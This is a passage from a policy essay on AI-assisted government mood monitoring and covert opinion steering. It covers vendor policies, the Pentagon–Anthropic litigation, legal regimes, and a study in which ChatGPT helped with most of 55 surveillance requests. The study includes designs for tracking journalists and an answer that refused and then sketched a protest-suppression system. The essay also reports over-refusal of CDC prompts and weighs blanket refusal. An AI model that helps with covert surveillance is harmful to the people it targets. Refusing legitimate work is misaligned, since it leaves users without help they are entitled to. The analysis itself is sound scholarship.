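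OpenAI comes closer to a definition in its principles for national security partnerships. It will not support domestic use of AI for "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring". It also rules out inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people to disadvantage them, and retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights. An agency that approves its own weekly count and limits it to public posts could argue that the work is authorised and constrained. OpenAI doesn't specify who must authorise the monitoring, and an agency's own approval is a much weaker check than a judge's. The definition also covers only people within the government's jurisdiction, so it doesn't protect a foreign population whose mood an intelligence service wants to follow.

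OpenAI expects its decisions on particular contracts to build up into something like case law. It promises to share those precedents within the company, so the people whose posts a customer reads may never learn which uses OpenAI allows.

### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

A dispute over who draws that line reached the courts in 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 their terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and do some intelligence collection, which ordinary customers' terms restricted more tightly. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic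 to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions, keeping those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways existing law does not address. He also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal.

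Anthropic's restriction would have had little effect on the Pentagon if Parnell is right about the law. But if Amodei is right, a project that read every American's public posts might be lawful, and the contract would be one of the few things preventing it. The dispute was largely about who would judge a doubtful case. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" or be labeled a supply chain risk, a designation for vendors that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. He also raised the possibility of using emergency production powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

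On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and punished it without first giving it a chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and relied instead on a loss of "trust". MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the order permanently blocked the designation but left the department free to choose another vendor by lawful means.

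The Pentagon was already turning to other AI companies. OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February ban, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Two more companies' chatbots had joined GenAI.mil by the end of August (Brandi Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). In September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

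The government was expected to fight Lin's ruling. Anthropic has meanwhile lost a separate case about a designation under a different procurement law. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026)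 thought a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The rulings concern how the government may treat a company that refuses. They don't settle whether the refusal was right, or whether counting angry posts would have been mass surveillance. The district court's findings show that a supplier may know little about how its product is used after the sale. Anthropic's restrictions for the department were purely contractual. The company could not directly see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

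### What ChatGPT did with 55 requests

Policies describe how companies intend their models to behave, but OpenAI concedes in the Model Spec that its models do not yet fully follow it. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Ayana Hussain and Nicholas Vincent (2026) gave ChatGPT 55 plainly worded surveillance requests and got substantive help with 33 of them.

The two researchers, at Simon Fraser University in Canada, based their requests on earlier work about AI risks and on reports of real surveillance systems. They sent each request in a new session on ChatGPT's public website, without logging in, and asked for either a one-paragraph answer or code. One person read every reply and recorded whether it gave real guidance. ChatGPT helped with six of the seven requests about physical infrastructure, such as camera networks, four of the 11 about disinformation and censorship, and two of the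 seven for largely automated monitoring.

Some of the answers resemble the work that agencies buy. One answer to a request about monitoring employees' messages was a design for a system that would look for "sustained negative sentiment" and send the personnel department a weekly dashboard. Another was a plan for following journalists and activists, with a daily briefing and a recommended follow-up for each person flagged. When asked about using AI to suppress protests, ChatGPT declined and then described in general terms how such a system would work. A test that looked only for words of refusal would have counted that answer as safe.

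The figure of 33 out of 55 applies only to this set of requests, which Hussain and Vincent wrote to explore what ChatGPT might produce. They warn that it can't show how often the model helps with surveillance in general. Many of the requests have innocent versions, since an airport might reasonably ask how to process hundreds of camera feeds. The study did not measure how often ChatGPT refuses legitimate requests. It covered one system between March and May 2026. OpenAI did not disclose which version it was running and has released newer models since. Two AI models that checked the human reviewer's labels agreed with between 84.5% and 95.5% of them, which supports the scoring but not the choice of requests.

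The requests also mostly asked for plans and code. An office that already has a monitoring system needs only labels, and a batch of posts with the instruction "positive, negative or neutral?" reveals far less about its purpose than a request to design the system does. ChatGPT would probably label the posts more readily, though the study did not test this.

### The argument for refusing

The argument's first premise is that a state that needs a person to read each complaint can watch only so many people, and that a language model removes this limit. The model's supplier therefore makes possible a kind of monitoring that was previously impractical. The premise is strong for Uyghur or Tibetan, where readers are scarce, but weaker for English, where keyword searches and older classifiers were sorting posts long before language models.

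The next premise is that the supplier can't tell which use will follow. Officials could use the same list of complaints to send engineers or police to the eastern districts. The model sees only a prompt and some posts, and in the Pentagon's case even the company could see nothing more. But a council that asks for district totals can do less harm to individuals than one that asks for account names, whatever either intends. The supplier can also ask about the purpose, although the buyer can lie.

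The case for refusing also assumes that the harm from a bad use outweighs the benefit lost from a good one. A police visit can silence a woman for years, while a town that is refused help can have its staff read 1,000 random posts in an afternoon. That comparison holds for a small town but not for a health ministry with half a million messages in languages its staff can't read, because refusing would leave those messages unread. Refusals also affect users with good reasons. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic worked with the government on a fix.

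If all three premises hold, refusing is the safer choice. But without the comparison of harms, the argument would also rule out spreadsheets and translation software, whose makers can't see how customers use them either. The argument therefore has to be made for each request, and can't justify refusing the whole subject.

### The argument for helping

Those who favour helping often start from the claim that others will do the work anyway. The evidence for this is good. The Pentagon replaced Claude within months, and the team behind the "Qianyue" tool had code that relied on a model anyone can download. But the claim supports less than it appears to. Let r be the chance that a refused customer finds a substitute, and q the quality of the substitute compared with the original, from 0 to 1. If the effects of the work are proportional to its quality, then refusing removes this share of them:

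1 − r·q

With r at 0.9 and q at 0.8, the share is 1 − 0.72, or 28%, of both the good and the bad effects. Refusing therefore prevents 28% of the net harm from a project that would do more harm than good, and gives up 28% of the net good from one that would do more good than harm. The substitute makes the decision matter less, but it doesn't turn a bad project into one worth helping. A company that refuses still loses the whole contract, which may be why companies find the argument so persuasive.

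Model quality can also greatly affect how much a refusal prevents. On basic tasks in Uyghur, the best model scored about twice as high as the small Llama model in the "Qianyue" code. A supplier whose model is much better at Uyghur than the alternatives would therefore prevent much more by refusing than one whose English model has a dozen equally good competitors.

A stronger argument for helping is that a rival's system might be worse for the people being monitored. If a careful supplier's system would delete account names after counting and a rival's would keep them, helping would protect people, even if they would have been better off with no system at all. But a company can't promise that the names will be deleted if it can't see what its customer does.

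People who favour helping also argue that the posts are already public. A woman who posts publicly about the local water has chosen to let anyone read it, so a council employee who reads her post breaks no confidence. This is a fair defence of reading and counting posts, but a poor one for a file that joins five years of her posts to her employer, address and car registration, because she never published that file. Nor does it cover guesses about her state of mind or what officials do to her as a result. People can avoid such collection only by posting less or to a smaller audience, so relying on this argument could leave fewer public posts to read.

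The third claim is that elected governments should decide. OpenAI argues that accountable democratic institutions should settle how governments use AI, rather than unaccountable regimes or "a small group of private actors". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a related point for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses. This is a serious objection to a company's veto, because voters can't dismiss Anthropic or OpenAI as they can a government. If a handful of firms all refused the same political work, they would be exercising a good deal of unelected power.

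The claim is only as strong as voters' ability to check the government. They can judge a monitoring programme if they know about it, but ICE required its contractor to keep its reports confidential. Covertly steering the electorate's mood is a deeper problem because it influences the people whose approval is supposed to make the government's decisions legitimate, so the government can't cite that approval as permission. The claim doesn't support monitoring by unelected governments. Even a government entitled to run a programme has no general right to a particular supplier's help, as Thayer and Judge Lin both accept.

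The last claim opposes refusal on the grounds that a model can't see how a customer uses its output. On this view, people who can see more should decide, such as the agency's lawyers, auditors and the courts. That is sensible where such people exist and check how the output is used. OpenAI writes that it should not deploy powerful AI where nobody appropriate can meaningfully oversee it.

When the purpose of a request is unclear, a language model can sometimes still help by changing what it provides. If a council asks who is angry about the water, the model can give a total for each district without names. The totals are all the water engineers need, and they are of little use to anyone who wants to track down the people who complained.

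### Six requests

Under both arguments, the answer changes as the work moves from reading what people submitted to deceiving them. The table applies the companies' rules to six requests from the town and adds a default answer to each, which further facts can change.

| Request | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's principles | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code the answers to an open survey | Allowed | Allowed | Help |
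| Summarise complaints sent to the city | Allowed | Allowed | Help |
| Count negative posts about an agency each week | Allowed as aggregate analysis, unless it serves a banned purpose | Undecided; depends on authorisation and limits | Help, with conditions |
| Name the angriest accounts | Banned without consent, apart from unclear safety cases | Banned if unauthorised, unconstrained or retaliatory | Refuse |
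| Test calming messages | Allowed if honest about the sponsor | Undecided; depends on what counts as manipulation | Help if the messages are true and signed |
| Run undisclosed personas | Banned | Against the red line on manipulation | Refuse |

**Coding an open survey.** People who answered the council's questionnaire expected the council to read their responses. A model can sort 3,000 of these into themes in keeping with that expectation, and staff can check its work against a sample. The answer changes if the council promised anonymity and now wants to know who wrote the rudest responses, or if the survey went to nine employees whose manager will recognise each of them by their complaints.

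**Summarising complaints to a city.** Complainants want the city to understand them, so refusing would mainly hurt the people the refusal was meant to protect. The main risk is that the summary omits important complaints. The Chinese monitoring agency that Pan and Chen studied dropped accusations of corruption against well-connected officials. A model should therefore decline an instruction to omit, for example, complaints about the deputy mayor's cousin, and it should link each theme to the original letters. Ranking residents by how often they complain would turn the job into monitoring individuals.

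An agency might ask a language model for a weekly count of negative posts about it. The people who wrote these posts were mostly talking to one another, so the agency can't claim they meant to contribute to its statistics. The case for helping is good if a water company publishes the count, deletes the account names, sets a minimum size for each group and uses the results to decide where to send repair crews. It is poor if the agency can arrest the people it is counting and puts the total in a threat report. ICE's request had both of these features, and the same contract asked for personal files on individuals.

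A model given only the counting task would have had none of this information, but a company negotiating the sale could have read the work statement. The decision whether to do such a count therefore belongs mainly to the company, which should also ask whether the agency has measured the classifier's errors.

A customer with a good purpose does not need to know which accounts are angriest. For example, engineers can repair a broken water main without knowing who swore about it. Anger is also a weak sign of danger, since someone planning an attack may write calmly or not at all, and even a fairly good classifier may be wrong about half the posts it flags.

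A specific threat against a person, or consent from the person being monitored, could change the answer. If there is a specific threat, the request should be to find threats, with a trained person reviewing each one before anybody acts. OpenAI's principles leave room for this, while Anthropic bars its general customers from using Claude to suggest whom the police should investigate. An example of consent is an adult asking ChatGPT to alert a friend if their messages suggest self-harm.

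**Testing calming messages.** The mayor could ask a model to write ten versions of an apology with a repair date and test them on volunteers. If the crew is digging, the date is honest, and the mayor signs the message, the model is helping residents learn something true. The same wording becomes harmful if no crew has gone out, because residents may stop pressing for repairs.

If the council measures success by how many residents know the repair date, it will favour clear messages, but if it counts negative posts, it may reward messages that merely keep people quiet. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, which predates the November rewrite, bans agents from "mass surveillance across multiple websites or platforms to send communications". A fully automatic loop that read the town's posts and messaged its residents would come close to breaking this rule.

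A language model should not run undisclosed personas for the mayor, even if the forty fake neighbours say only true things about the repair. The accounts still deceive residents about who is speaking and how many people agree, which is why Anthropic bans fake accounts that mislead people about "how widely a view is held". The claim that others will do it anyway does not justify helping, because the work does net harm whoever supplies it. The mayor's election does not justify it either, because voters can't judge her on posts they don't know are hers. A model can help when there is nobody to deceive, as in a simulation where every account is a model, or when volunteers have agreed to take part in a study that might try to persuade them. Outside such studies, the mayor can post the same facts under her own name.

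## Governance options at each step

When a company refuses a monitoring job, the customer can take it to another company, but a law applies to the customer whichever model it uses. Lawmakers can regulate how an agency collects posts, what it infers from them, how it reports the results and how it acts on them. Most existing law protects named individuals or restricts particular technologies, so it largely doesn't cover a weekly measure of a town's mood.

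### Collecting posts

In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep a "record describing how any individual exercises rights guaranteed by the First Amendment", which protects free speech. A file of one person's complaints about ICE is such a record. But an agency may keep it if a statute or the person authorises it, or if it is pertinent to authorised law enforcement, an exception ICE would presumably cite. The act doesn't cover city councils or local police. It protects only citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student can't rely on it.

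According to Ball (2026), *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, federal agencies also lawfully buy bulk datasets that can reveal who is behind an anonymous account. Using X once to log in to a delivery service may be enough to link the account to a home address. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for some of these purchases, but the Senate did not vote on it.

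Anyone who sues over being monitored must first persuade the court to hear the case. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), civilians challenged the US Army's monitoring of political activity. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they could not sue merely because the programme made them afraid to speak. They had to show a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one. That requirement makes aggregate monitoring especially hard to challenge. A resident who stops posting because the council counts angry posts has lost something, but the council has taken no action against her in particular.

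Three unions are now testing how far that ruling reaches. The *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and others filed for the unions, accuses the government of using AI to search the posts of noncitizens living lawfully in the country for views it dislikes. EFF's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues that *Laird* concerned monitoring that did not single out any viewpoint, and that the plaintiffs there could point only to possible future misuse. In the unions' case, the lawyers say, officials announced which views they were looking for, threatened the people who held them and revoked visas. One union member awaiting an immigration decision stayed away from Labor Day activities.

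The government disputes that it monitors every member of the unions suing it. Femia (2026), in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, announced in October that the case would go ahead. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case like this assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the unions still have to prove them.

Other challenges have had mixed results. In 2023 a federal judge dismissed a complaint about requiring visa applicants to disclose their social media accounts, citing the discretion that Congress and the president have over immigration (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2023). In September 2025 another judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens at universities, according to The Intercept (2025). In these cases, the courts were more willing to protect people from being punished for their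 speech than from having it collected.

Under European data-protection law, national authorities can investigate and fine on their own initiative, so enforcement does not depend on a victim who can prove harm. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing data that reveals political opinions, with exceptions, including one for data that a person has "manifestly made public". That exception probably covers the woman's post about the water main but not a guess about how she votes. A separate directive lets police process data on political opinions only where strictly necessary, and national security falls outside EU law.

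A better rule for both places would let an agency collect public posts only for a published purpose and forbid it to match them with bought data. Software would replace each account name with a random code on arrival, and the agency would destroy both the codes and the posts every week. The posts would have to go too because anyone can paste a public post into a search engine and find its author. A data-protection authority could check the servers, as could the inspectors general in the United States, who audit federal agencies from within. The agency could still spot someone who posts forty times in a week, but it could no longer follow the same people over months.

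### Inferring moods

The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines emotion recognition as based on biometric data, meaning data about the body or behaviour, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. In guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission says the ban does not cover sentiment analysis of written text but does cover inferring emotions from how someone types. A school could therefore use a model to identify unhappy pupils from their essays without breaching this ban, but not from their typing rhythm.

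Emotion recognition elsewhere counts as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight, but the same definition applies, and it excludes text. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* adds that the definition seems to cover individuals, not groups. A ministry's dashboard of angry posts therefore falls outside the emotion rules because it uses text and, on this reading, because it reports on groups.

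The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a practice the AI Act permits can still be unlawful under the GDPR. In 2022, Hungary's data-protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices, and it treated the recordings as ordinary personal data. It could presumably take the same approach to text.

The AI Act also bans some kinds of social scoring. The Commission's examples include a municipality that scores residents' trustworthiness from behaviour such as returning library books late, then withdraws benefits from those with low scores. But police may score individuals on behaviour from many parts of their lives if the data are relevant to crime and the consequences are proportionate.

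The act's two relevant high-risk categories are police profiling during investigations and systems intended to influence how people vote. The duties for these categories don't apply yet. The law firm Cooley lists the dates when they will, following an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation, social scoring, and emotion inference at work and in schools | 2 February 2025 |
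| Notice that a chatbot is AI; labels on some AI-written text | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans, on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Most high-risk duties outside regulated products | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

By Cooley's dates, a system built for a police force may have until 2030 to comply.

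American law has no equivalent. *Stop the Chill* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress bar any police agency that receives federal money from using AI for sentiment analysis of whole populations. Health agencies could still count worries about a vaccine, and police could still look for specific threats. Defining a whole population would be hard, since a police force might claim that everyone using one protest hashtag was a narrower group.

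A minimum group size, like the one in Anthropic's Clio, would limit what health agencies and police could infer about small groups, but readers could sometimes still work out figures for smaller groups by comparing published ones. Suppose the minimum is 20, and the council reports that 31 of the 52 people who posted from the eastern district were afraid, as were 27 of the 48 who posted from the district but not from Mill Lane. Both groups meet the minimum, but subtracting one from the other shows that all four people who posted from Mill Lane were afraid. To prevent this, the council would have to stick to one fixed set of districts or add small random errors to its figures.

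A figure for 20 people would also be too inaccurate to use. Take again the classifier with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, in a town where 10% of posts are truly negative. If each person posts once and the classifier's mistakes are independent, the 95% margin of error on the corrected share for a group of n people is

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.75 × √n) ≈ 0.80 / √n

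For a group of 20 people, the margin of error is 18 points either way, which is useless when the true figure is 10%. Reducing it to five points takes about 260 people. A minimum group size chosen for accuracy would also protect privacy.

A health agency could work with a minimum of 260 people per figure in a city. In a rural area where only 40 people post, it would get no figure and would have to telephone the clinic instead. The places missing from its map would often be the ones that already get the least attention. The rule would prevent a police force from ranking the angriest accounts, and officers would need the usual legal grounds to investigate one person. But it would not protect large groups. Uyghurs number in the millions, far above the minimum, and a neighbourhood of 5,000 people could get extra patrols because its posts sounded angry.

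### Reporting the results

American agencies must announce many of their systems but not what the systems find. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, explains in *Social Media Monitoring* that federal agencies must assess the privacy effects of technology that handles personal information and publish a notice when they keep records that staff can look up by name. It describes the Department of Homeland Security's notices as full of jargon and vague about what the department does. A system that stored only totals might need neither document. Europe will have a register of high-risk AI systems, but police entries go into a section that the public can't see.

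Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether monitoring works. In 2016 the department piloted several programmes for checking immigrants' social media, and its inspector general found that it had not measured whether they were effective. The immigration service's own review of 12,000 refugee applicants and 1,500 people seeking other immigration benefits found that social media had helped in "a small number of cases" and that staff could not reliably match accounts to applicants.

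One option is to require state agencies to publish their mood reports. Each report would give the question put to the model, the number of posts, the error rates on a fresh hand-labelled sample, the results and what the agency did about them. Publishing would mostly help a health agency. If worry about a vaccine's side effects rose from 8% of posts to 12%, doctors could prepare to answer patients' questions and a pollster could check the figure against a survey. The report might also spread the worry, so the agency would be wise to address the concern in the same report.

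A police force would find publication more awkward because it would have to explain why it was counting negative references to itself. Having to explain this is part of the value of publication. The force could withhold names and search terms and still publish how many threats it found, how many people it investigated and how many of those cases were false alarms. The Department of Homeland Security has given only a percentage rise in death threats against officers, and a rule like this would have required it to publish the number of threats each year.

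Publication discourages some speech, because it reminds people that the state is reading what they write. Views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell only after newspapers revealed the National Security Agency's surveillance. But secrecy just postpones that effect until the programme leaks, and until then nobody can object to the programme. An independent auditor, such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, would have to enforce the duty to publish. Otherwise an agency could publish only the reports that flattered it.

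### Acting on the results

The AI Act's ban on manipulative AI covers supplying or using a system only if three conditions hold. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must aim to impair, or actually impair, people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make one they would not otherwise have made. Significant harm must also result or be reasonably likely.

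Forty AI-run neighbours that hid the mayor's role would meet the first two conditions. They might meet the third if they turned residents against the new water mains before a vote. Significant harm would be hard to prove, especially because the one long experiment with hidden persuasion found a tiny effect. A campaign that only cheered people up might not change any decision. The Commission also wants regulators to read the bans narrowly. A company that broke this ban could be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

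Labelling rules cover more cases. Under European Commission guidelines (2026), AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest needs a label, unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. A weather service must label an unreviewed storm warning on social media, but not a safety warning that an official has approved. The identity of whoever is responsible should be easy to find, so the mayor could not claim this exception for invented neighbours.

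However, these labels only show that a machine wrote the text, so they don't reveal whether a government ordered it. The mayor could mark all forty accounts as AI-generated and still hide that they were hers. If her staff typed the posts by hand, as officials did in Zhanggong, the rule would not apply. Chatbots must also tell people that they are AI, but Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes an exception for undercover AI agents authorised by law to fight crime.

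The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and civic debate. Among other measures, it suggests that platforms prominently mark fake images, audio and video, whatever tool produced them, but that measure does not mention fake text. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request a platform's internal data through a national regulator. In principle, this data could show whether a platform had demoted posts about a water shortage.

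Outside enforcement of this kind depends on researchers being free to do the work. In May 2025 the US State Department told consular officers to check visa applicants for work in content moderation, fact-checking or disinformation research. On 14 July 2026 a federal judge suspended the policy, according to Biz Legal Services (2026). Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* describes the ruling as temporary and based on the researchers' likely success in showing that the policy targeted protected viewpoints.

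The American rule closest to a ban on covert steering is in Congress's spending laws, which forbid agencies to pay for "publicity or propaganda" that Congress has not authorised. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) applies this to messages that hide an agency's role. In 2015 it found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken the rule by having supporters share a ready-made message about clean water, which reached about 1.8 million people without identifying the agency as its author. The rule predates language models, but it applies whether a person or a model writes the message. It covers only federal money, and the GAO can report a breach but can't punish anyone.

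A public register could extend that rule to every level of government. Each paid or automated state message would name the body behind it, and the register would record the message's text, intended audience and any other versions the agency had tested. For a health agency, this would mean little more than extra paperwork. The agency could still pay local doctors, whom some people trust more than a ministry, to speak if their posts disclosed the payment. A police force would need an exception for undercover accounts. A judge should approve each exception for a particular investigation, and none should cover messages meant to change public opinion of the police.

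Separating the office that measures mood from the office that sends messages would weaken the closed loop, because the people writing the mayor's messages could no longer adjust them daily to push down the number of complaints. At a health agency, complete separation would do harm during an outbreak, because the people answering rumours have to know what the rumours are. The agency could instead let its press office see the mood report when the public does, and judge the press office by how many people know the facts or get vaccinated.

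In a police force, the more important barrier is between staff who count opinions and officers who investigate people. Counting staff could pass on a specific threat but nothing else. This barrier is only as reliable as the authority in charge of both groups. In Nazi Germany, the SD compiled the mood reports and Goebbels's ministry ran the propaganda, but both answered to the same leaders, whom the public could not remove.

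China regulates the same activities with a different aim. Rules in force since March 2022 require companies that run recommendation algorithms to promote "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy". Companies whose algorithms could shape public opinion or mobilise people must register them with the Cyberspace Administration within ten working days. The rules also ban companies from using algorithms to create fake accounts or manipulate trending lists. Some of these rules are stricter on paper than American law, but the regulator that keeps the register also ran the 2025 campaign against gloomy posts. The rules stop companies from steering opinion against the state's wishes but do not similarly limit the state.

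### When a government ignores the limits

Critics object that such limits bind only those who obey the law. The Intercept's account partly supports them. Weeks after the ruling for the university professors, the State Department announced it was revoking the visas of people who had criticised the activist Charlie Kirk online after his assassination. Foreign operators with fake accounts have even less reason to follow a European labelling rule. Ball raises a harder problem. An administration could argue that existing law already permits mass monitoring, and if it won that argument, it could monitor people without breaking the law.

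The objection that later officials can break the rules is strongest against rules about how officials may use data they already hold. Suppose a council keeps five years of named posts and promises never to give them to the police. A later mayor can break that promise in an afternoon. If the council had deleted the names and posts each week, the new mayor would have to buy the software, find staff willing to do the work and start collecting again. Deletion would delay abuse, and more people would know about it, but abuse would still be possible because much of the old material would remain on the platforms.

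Legal limits also affect people other than the one giving the orders. Contractors can be sued and may refuse the work, auditors can ask for records, and an official who leaks a document can point to the rule that was broken. None of this works where courts and newspapers answer to the ruler, so these limits offer little to people in Xinjiang. Keeping files on its own residents does not help a democracy defend against foreign fake accounts, which it can look for through the platforms without scoring how anyone feels about the council.
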